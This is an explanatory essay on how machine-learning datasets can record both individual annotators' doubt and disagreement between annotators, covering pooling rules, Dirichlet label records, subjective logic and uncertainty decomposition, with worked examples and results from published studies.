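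Part of the remaining error comes from annotators' own inconsistency. Xu and Jurgens cite research by Gavin Abercrombie and others in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If someone answered yes-or-no questions this inconsistently, and each answer were an independent draw from their own probabilities of saying yes or no to that item, even a model with exactly the right probabilities would predict between 75% and 85% of the answers. It would reach 85% if the person were equally unsure about every item, but only 75% if they were certain about half the items and equally likely to say yes or no to the rest. The best irony system was right 71% of the time.

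A model that doesn't allow for accidental labels can treat them as the annotator's views. If an annotator has labelled three jokes about lawyers and clicked "offensive" by mistake on two, a flexible model may learn that they object to jokes about lawyers. Pulling each person's estimates towards the population average reduces this problem, but it also understates unusual views that the person really holds.

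Models could sometimes predict the shares well without using annotators' identities. The system in *Uncertain (Mis)Takes at LeWiDi-2025* (Staliūnaitė and Vlachos, 2025) uses no information about individual annotators. It prompts a language model to explain why each label might be right, then measures how many different meanings the explanations have. It tied for first place at predicting the shares on VariErr. Still, the three best teams overall predicted each person's labels first and calculated the shares from them. In the 2023 competition, a network that predicted each annotator's labels did no better than an ordinary one. *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023) argues that the scoring was at fault because it measured only the overall level of disagreement.

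Every annotator in the 2025 test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition shows how well models predict the labels of annotators they were trained on. Deng's results suggest that the advantage disappears with new annotators.

### When nobody recorded the identities

Suppose two ambiguous pictures each divide people evenly between "pink" and "grey". The same half of the population might say "pink" both times, or people might split independently on each picture, so that a quarter say "pink" twice. Each picture gets 50% "pink" either way, so we can't tell these cases apart without linking each person's answers. A random code for each annotator would be enough to do this, without names or demographic details.

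Some researchers try to recover groups of answers instead of people. Zhang (2021), in *Towards More Robust Natural Language Understanding*, built a set of "artificial annotators" that imitate the main clusters of answers people give when they disagree about a sentence pair. Together, they are meant to identify ambiguous pairs, and Zhang reports that they handled such pairs better than ordinary networks did. But an artificial annotator doesn't correspond to any particular person, because people whose answers fall in the same cluster on one sentence pair may be spread across several clusters on the next.

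In *SeedBERT*, Sampath, Lin and Morency (2023) tried to do something harder and recover the spread of opinion from a single aggregated label per item. They trained several copies of BERT on the same labels, each with a different random starting point for its final layer, and treated the copies as annotators. They tested this on 500 clips from film reviews, for which five people had each chosen the speaker's main emotion. The copies' majority vote was right 31% of the time, compared with 20% for a single BERT and 28% for the better of two networks that had access to individual ratings. All these scores are low, and they measure only how well each method predicts one emotion per clip.

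When Sampath and colleagues let people select every emotion they noticed, agreement beyond chance rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Many people who disagreed about the main emotion had noticed the same mixture, which an aggregated label of "happiness" doesn't record. The copies of the model may still disagree more about clips with mixed emotions, but that disagreement comes from the words in the clips and the copies' random starting points, since the labels don't show how the annotators divided.

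## How can one label record both doubt within people and division between them?

Suppose a dataset has room for one record per item, and every annotator has stated a probability for each label. The usual record is the arithmetic mean of those probabilities. The main alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the N people's probabilities for a label, takes the Nth root and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

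arithmetic: p(k) = (p₁(k) + … + p_N(k)) / N

geometric: p(k) = (p₁(k) × … × p_N(k))^(1/N) / Z

Here Z is the sum of the unscaled geometric means over all the labels. The two rules can give very different results. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one person gives an outcome a probability of 0.1% and another gives it 50%. The arithmetic mean is about 25%, but the geometric mean is about 3% because it gives more weight to people who are nearly certain.

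For the three groups looking at the photographed garment, the choice of rule makes little difference.

| Group | Arithmetic mean for "blue" | Unscaled geometric means ("blue", "white") | Geometric mean for "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (everyone torn) | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B (half certain of each) | 0.5 | 0, 0 | Undefined |
| C (half at 0.9, half at 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5 |

In group B, half the members give each label a probability of zero, so both products are zero and the rescaling divides zero by zero. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that the geometric rule amounts to averaging people's log-odds. In group C, these are about +2.2 and −2.2, which cancel out. In group B, they are plus and minus infinity, which have no average, so the rule only works if everyone gives every outcome a nonzero probability.

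If 999 people are 99% sure of "blue" and one person is certain of "white", the geometric mean gives "white" 100%, because that one person gave every other colour a probability of zero. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this a veto and counts it as an advantage when members of a group need to rule out outcomes they detest. In a labelling project, it would let one careless annotator overrule everyone else.

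Both rules find the compromise distribution that is closest, on average, to everyone's, but they measure closeness differently. The averaged label doesn't record how close the compromise is. For the arithmetic mean, the average divergence of people's distributions from the compromise is the mutual information between label and annotator, which is 0 in group A and 0.53 bits in group C. For the geometric mean, the equivalent figure is −log₂ Z, which is 0 in group A and 0.74 bits in group C. Either figure would distinguish the two groups, so the simplest way to improve an averaged label is to store the corresponding figure with it.

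### A distribution of distributions

A more ambitious record describes the whole spread of individual distributions. The usual tool is the Dirichlet distribution, which gives a probability density to every possible list of label probabilities p₁, …, p_K:

f(p) = Γ(α₀) / (Γ(α₁) × … × Γ(α_K)) × p₁^(α₁ − 1) × … × p_K^(α_K − 1)

The record consists of K positive numbers, α₁ to α_K, whose sum is α₀. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and the factor containing it makes the total probability 1. The average probability of label k is α_k/α₀, so the record includes the ordinary averaged label. The larger α₀ is, the more tightly people cluster around that average.

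With two labels, the density is a curve over one person's chance of saying "blue". If we split the variance of the labels into parts within and between people, as before, the part between people is 1/(α₀ + 1) of the total.

| Group | α for "blue" and "white" | Shape of the curve | Share of variance between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (approximately) | 500, 500 | A narrow spike at 0.5 | 0.1% |
| B (approximately) | 0.01, 0.01 | Nearly everything at 0 and 1 | 98% |
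| C | 0.28, 0.28 | A U, high at both ends | 64% |

Groups A and B lie at the two extremes. *Leveraging Noisy Manual Labels as Useful Information* (2025) describes the same limits. As α₀ grows, the individual distributions cluster around the average, and as α₀ approaches zero, they approach complete certainty. At α = (1, 1), the curve is flat.

The three records now differ despite having the same average, but they are still rough descriptions. For example, the values for group C match its mean and variance, but they imply a mean individual entropy of 0.41 bits when the true figure is 0.47. Group D, in which 64% of people are certain and the rest are torn, would get the same record as group C. Records for three or more labels are also limited because a single α₀ sets the spread for all of them. Suppose everyone gives "truck" 20%, but half put the remaining 80% on "car" and half put it on "van".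 A Dirichlet distribution that allows for the disagreement over cars and vans also implies that people disagree about trucks.

### Dirichlet records for emotions

In *Estimating the Uncertainty in Emotion Class Labels with Utterance-Specific Dirichlet Priors*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a network to produce a separate Dirichlet distribution for each spoken utterance. They used IEMOCAP, a collection of 10,039 utterances by ten actors. Three annotators labelled each utterance and could choose several emotions if they heard a mixture. All three agreed on 24% of the utterances. Another 25% had no single most popular label, and researchers normally discard these.

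For an utterance with M labels, the network's loss is

−(1/M) Σ log f(label m)

where f is the Dirichlet density that the network predicts and each label is a list of probabilities. Wu and colleagues compare two cases. In one, three annotators choose three different emotions. In the other, all three annotators choose all three emotions. The averaged label is a third for each emotion in both cases, but they say that their loss tells the cases apart.

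One label can record both if each annotator's choices enter the formula as a single distribution. Three people who each give a third to every emotion would then pull the curve towards the centre, as in group A, while three people with different single choices would push it towards the corners, as in group B. But the paper defines every label as a hard label. Under that definition, the loss can't distinguish the two groups, because nine hard labels, three for each emotion, have the same average loss as three hard labels, one for each. The difference would rarely matter, since annotators chose more than one emotion in only 1,272 of 30,117 judgements, or about 4%.

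The method did help with the simpler task of distinguishing utterances that had a single most popular label from those that did not. Combining the Dirichlet loss with ordinary soft-label training scored 0.856, compared with 0.834 for soft labels alone and 0.795 for majority labels, where 1 is perfect. The results overlapped across the five rounds of testing. The task depends only on how annotators voted, so a good score doesn't show that the network can identify why they voted that way.

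### Turning a label into an opinion

*Subjective Logic Encodings* starts from individual annotators and uses more information about each of them. It represents an annotator's judgement as an "opinion", which consists of a belief b(k) in each label and an uncertainty u, all adding up to 1. It also needs a starting probability a(k) for each label, which the researchers set equal for all labels. An opinion converts directly into a Dirichlet distribution:

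α_k = 2b(k)/u + K × a(k)

Suppose Ann labels the garment "blue". A project might convert her confidence rating into an uncertainty of 0.2, and estimate her reliability at 0.9.

1. Her label and confidence give a belief of 0.8 in "blue", 0 in "white" and an uncertainty of 0.2.
2. Multiplying the beliefs by her reliability reduces 0.8 to 0.72. The lost belief becomes uncertainty, which rises to 0.28.
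3. The formula turns this into α = (2 × 0.72/0.28 + 1, 1), or about (6.14, 1). The average probability of "blue" is 6.14/7.14, or 86%.

Bob is equally confident and reliable but says "white", so his record is (1, 6.14). The method combines opinions with cumulative fusion, which treats each annotator as a new piece of evidence and adds up the part of each α value above the starting value of 1. Ann and Bob together get (6.14, 6.14), a distribution with a single hump centred on 50%.

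This is a poor description of two confident people who disagree, because the curve peaks at 50%, an answer neither of them gave. Two annotators who are each torn between the labels could produce the same record. Suppose each gives both labels 50%, with the same uncertainty of 0.2 about that answer and the same reliability. Each gets (3.57, 3.57), and fusing them gives (6.14, 6.14) again.

If annotators express their doubt through u instead, the result is almost the reverse of what we want. Suppose Ann and Bob keep their labels but each have an uncertainty of 0.9. Their combined record is about (1.2, 1.2), which is nearly flat. Doubtful annotators therefore produce a wide curve and confident ones a narrow curve, whereas in the earlier table the torn group had the narrow spike. This happens because the width of a fused opinion describes how much evidence there is about one shared distribution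 of labels, not how much people disagree.

In the extreme case, every member of a group is certain and fully reliable. According to the paper, their fused opinion then has no uncertainty and is equivalent to an ordinary soft label. Group B would therefore end up as a spike at 50%, just like group A.

Subjective logic works better when each item has a single answer that annotators may misjudge, as with a blurry photograph. The researchers simulated ten annotators who distorted a known distribution to varying degrees. When the annotators were unreliable and often unsure, the fused opinions identified the most probable label with an F1 score of 0.61, compared with 0.19 for averaging. Most of this advantage came from knowing which annotators were unreliable. After the researchers removed those annotators' labels, the scores were 0.83 for the fused opinions and 0.80 for averaging.

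Results on real data were mixed. The researchers knew of no dataset that recorded disagreement, confidence and reliability together. On CIFAR-10S, where annotators had stated probabilities, networks trained on fused opinions had an F1 score of 0.649, compared with 0.661 for those trained on averaged labels. On a collection of medical sentences, the networks trained on fused opinions did slightly better (0.757 against 0.751).

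### When the curve shows only a shortage of labels

A Dirichlet distribution can record both doubt within people and division between them, but not if we fit it to a single hard label per person. For example, the standard way of updating a Dirichlet distribution starts with a flat curve and adds 1 to α_k for every label k. After one "blue" and one "white", the record is (2, 2), and the curve has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. After 50 of each, the record is (51, 51), and the standard deviation is 5 points. If the labels came from group B, people are still just as divided, and the curve has narrowed only because we know the population average more precisely.

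*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) keeps these quantities apart. It deals with experts' numerical scores and splits the variance of a new score into three parts:

total = variance within annotators + variance between annotators + uncertainty about the average

Collecting more labels reduces the last part of the formula but not the variance between annotators, which is a property of the people. A Dirichlet curve that narrows as labels come in therefore measures the last part, even if its users call it disagreement.

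Other ways of fitting the curve give other answers, and the answer depends more on the method than on the annotators:

| What the method assumes about hard labels | What it gives for both group A and group B |
|---|---|
| Each label is that person's whole distribution | Everyone is certain, as in group B |
| All labels for an item come from one shared distribution | With enough labels, a spike at 50%, as in group A |
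| Each person has their own distribution and gives one label | Any value of α₀ fits equally well |

*Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) uses the assumption in the middle row and trains a network on the number of annotators who chose each expression. This makes good use of the vote counts. The curve can show how much the shares vary among faces that the network represents similarly, but not whether the people who voted on one face were individually unsure.

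The last row describes an ordinary labelling project most accurately, and it does not determine the spread. The probability that a new person says "blue" is α₁/α₀, which is one half for both (500, 500) and (0.01, 0.01). Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that this problem affects a family of networks that predict Dirichlet distributions. They trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples, changing only the random starting values. With one common type of loss, the predicted α values varied widely from network to network.

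Developers usually add a penalty to stop the spread from drifting, but the strength of the penalty then largely determines the spread. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) show that another type of loss has the opposite problem, because it rewards a network for predicting a single spike no matter how little data it has seen. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) concludes that no loss seems to reliably reward an honest spread when the only feedback is single labels.

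These papers are about a network's uncertainty over the one true probability list for each item. Bengs and colleagues point out that properly estimating a Dirichlet distribution would require a sample of such lists, which cannot exist when an item has only one. Annotators each have their own probability list for an item, so a project can collect a sample by asking each person to state probabilities or to label the same item several times, and then fit a Dirichlet distribution to it.

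### Keeping the labels and adding two figures

A project that has collected such data may not need a Dirichlet distribution. It can publish every answer with an anonymous annotator number and, for each item, add the mean individual entropy, which measures doubt within people, and the mutual information, which measures disagreement between them. As shown earlier, the two measures add up to the entropy of the average.

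For example, suppose five people give "blue" probabilities of 90%, 80%, 60%, 20% and 10%.

| | Stated probabilities | The same people's clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Average for "blue" | 52% | 60% |
| Entropy of the average | 1.00 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Mean individual entropy | 0.67 bits | Unknown |
| Disagreement | 0.33 bits | Unknown |

About two-thirds of the entropy comes from people's own doubts, although the votes split three to two. A program that applied the formula to the clicks would treat each person as certain and report 0 bits of doubt and 0.97 bits of disagreement. One click doesn't show how certain a person is, so a dataset with one click per person should leave both entries blank.

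Differences in how people use percentages affect both figures. A small panel also makes disagreement look too low, because its average lies closer to its own members' answers than the population's average does. With five people, the variance between their answers is a fifth too low on average unless we divide by four instead of five. The two figures also can't show whether a 20% minority opposes everyone else or opinions are spread out evenly, so there is good reason to publish the individual answers, which can show this.

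*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) distinguishes four levels of detail for releasing labels: one label per item, the share of annotators who chose each label, every annotator's labels under an anonymous code, and those same labels with the annotators' social and demographic information. It recommends at least the third, along with a description of how the project recruited annotators and assigned their work.

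The codes let them compare individual annotators and groups with the majority, which a table of shares would not allow. In GoEmotions, 27 of the 82 annotators agreed only weakly with the majority label for "disgust" (below 0.3, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). In a dataset of sentiment labels, Black annotators agreed with the majority slightly less than White annotators did (0.37 against 0.42 on average). Differences by gender and politics were not statistically significant.

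A few datasets, including CIFAR-10S, store each person's doubts. Another is *dopanim* (2024), a collection of pictures of easily confused animals. Its annotators could spread scores over all the possible species, and the dataset also includes information about the annotators. Anyone can calculate the two figures from records like these, or fit a Dirichlet distribution to them, but neither summary is enough to recover the original answers.

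### Can a trained model keep them apart?

Many networks already output two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the part that a better model could not remove, and epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has failed to learn. These two kinds don't correspond to doubt within people and disagreement between them. If a model isn't told who is answering, it can't predict the next reply from group B any better than from group A, so the full bit of entropy is aleatoric in both cases.

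The confusion is understandable because the formula is the same. Developers train several networks, or sample several versions of one, and use them in place of the people in the earlier equation. The mean entropy of the networks' predictions is the aleatoric estimate, and the disagreement among them is the epistemic estimate. But all the networks are trained on the same labels. If they learn group B's average perfectly, each will predict 50/50, and their disagreement will be zero.

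Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, work out when such a split has a definite meaning. In their example, a model gives many X-rays a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Either every scan is ambiguous, or half clearly need a cast and half clearly don't, and the model can't tell which. One label per scan can't distinguish these cases, but if two doctors label each scan, they disagree half the time in the first case and never in the second. The researchers prove that a model that correctly predicts the full mixture of such cases also gives the correct aleatoric uncertainty, on average, across scans that receive the same prediction. Two labels per scan are enough when uncertainty is measured by variance.

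This method separates ambiguous scans from clear ones, but it doesn't show whether each doctor is torn or the doctors are evenly divided, because two different doctors disagree half the time in either case. Telling these cases apart takes a second answer from the same doctor, as it did with the garment.

In practice, models struggle even to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested 18 methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Twelve of them could produce both estimates with the entropy formula. For all twelve, the rank correlation between the two estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, which suggests that they were largely measuring the same thing. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve.

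Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet, so models also know less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They got a correlation of 0.15 by pairing an ordinary network's uncertainty with a separate measure of how unlike the training data an image is. So the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated, but the formula doesn't do it reliably.

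They also measured each method's rank correlation with the entropy of annotators' labels, and nearly all fell between 0.37 and 0.46. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) found correlations of 0.24 to 0.55 on two other image collections, and some cases where models were unanimous about images that divided people. On photographs of faces, *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that annotator disagreement had a correlation of 0.66 with the aleatoric estimate, but also 0.59 with the epistemic one.

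Soft labels have not clearly solved the problem. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) trained a language model on the share of GoEmotions annotators who chose each of 28 emotions. They drew 30 versions of the model's final layer and used the entropy formula to split its uncertainty. They then checked whether annotators disagreed most about the emotions with high aleatoric uncertainty.

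| Training labels | Correlation, validation data | Correlation, test data | Best rival method, validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Hard | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

The method did better than its rivals, but hard labels did better than soft ones. These figures are very imprecise because there were only 23 or 24 emotions to compare. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.49 runs from 0.10 to 0.78. The model's predictions were also closer to the annotators' shares than its rivals' predictions were, until the researchers applied temperature scaling to all of them. After that, a rival that combined five separately trained final layers was closer.

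Training an output specifically for disagreement seems more promising. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) does this and reports a correlation of 0.79 between the model's aleatoric estimate and annotators' disagreement, compared with 0.52 when the model was trained without annotator labels. The quality of the epistemic estimate hardly changed, which suggests that the two outputs don't interfere with each other.

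The same approach could work for doubt and disagreement if the training data contained both. A developer could give a network one output for the mean individual entropy and another for the mutual information, and score each against the corresponding value from the data. CIFAR-10S and dopanim include the annotators' stated probabilities, which this would require, but CIFAR-10S has only about six answers per picture, so its measure of disagreement would be noisy.
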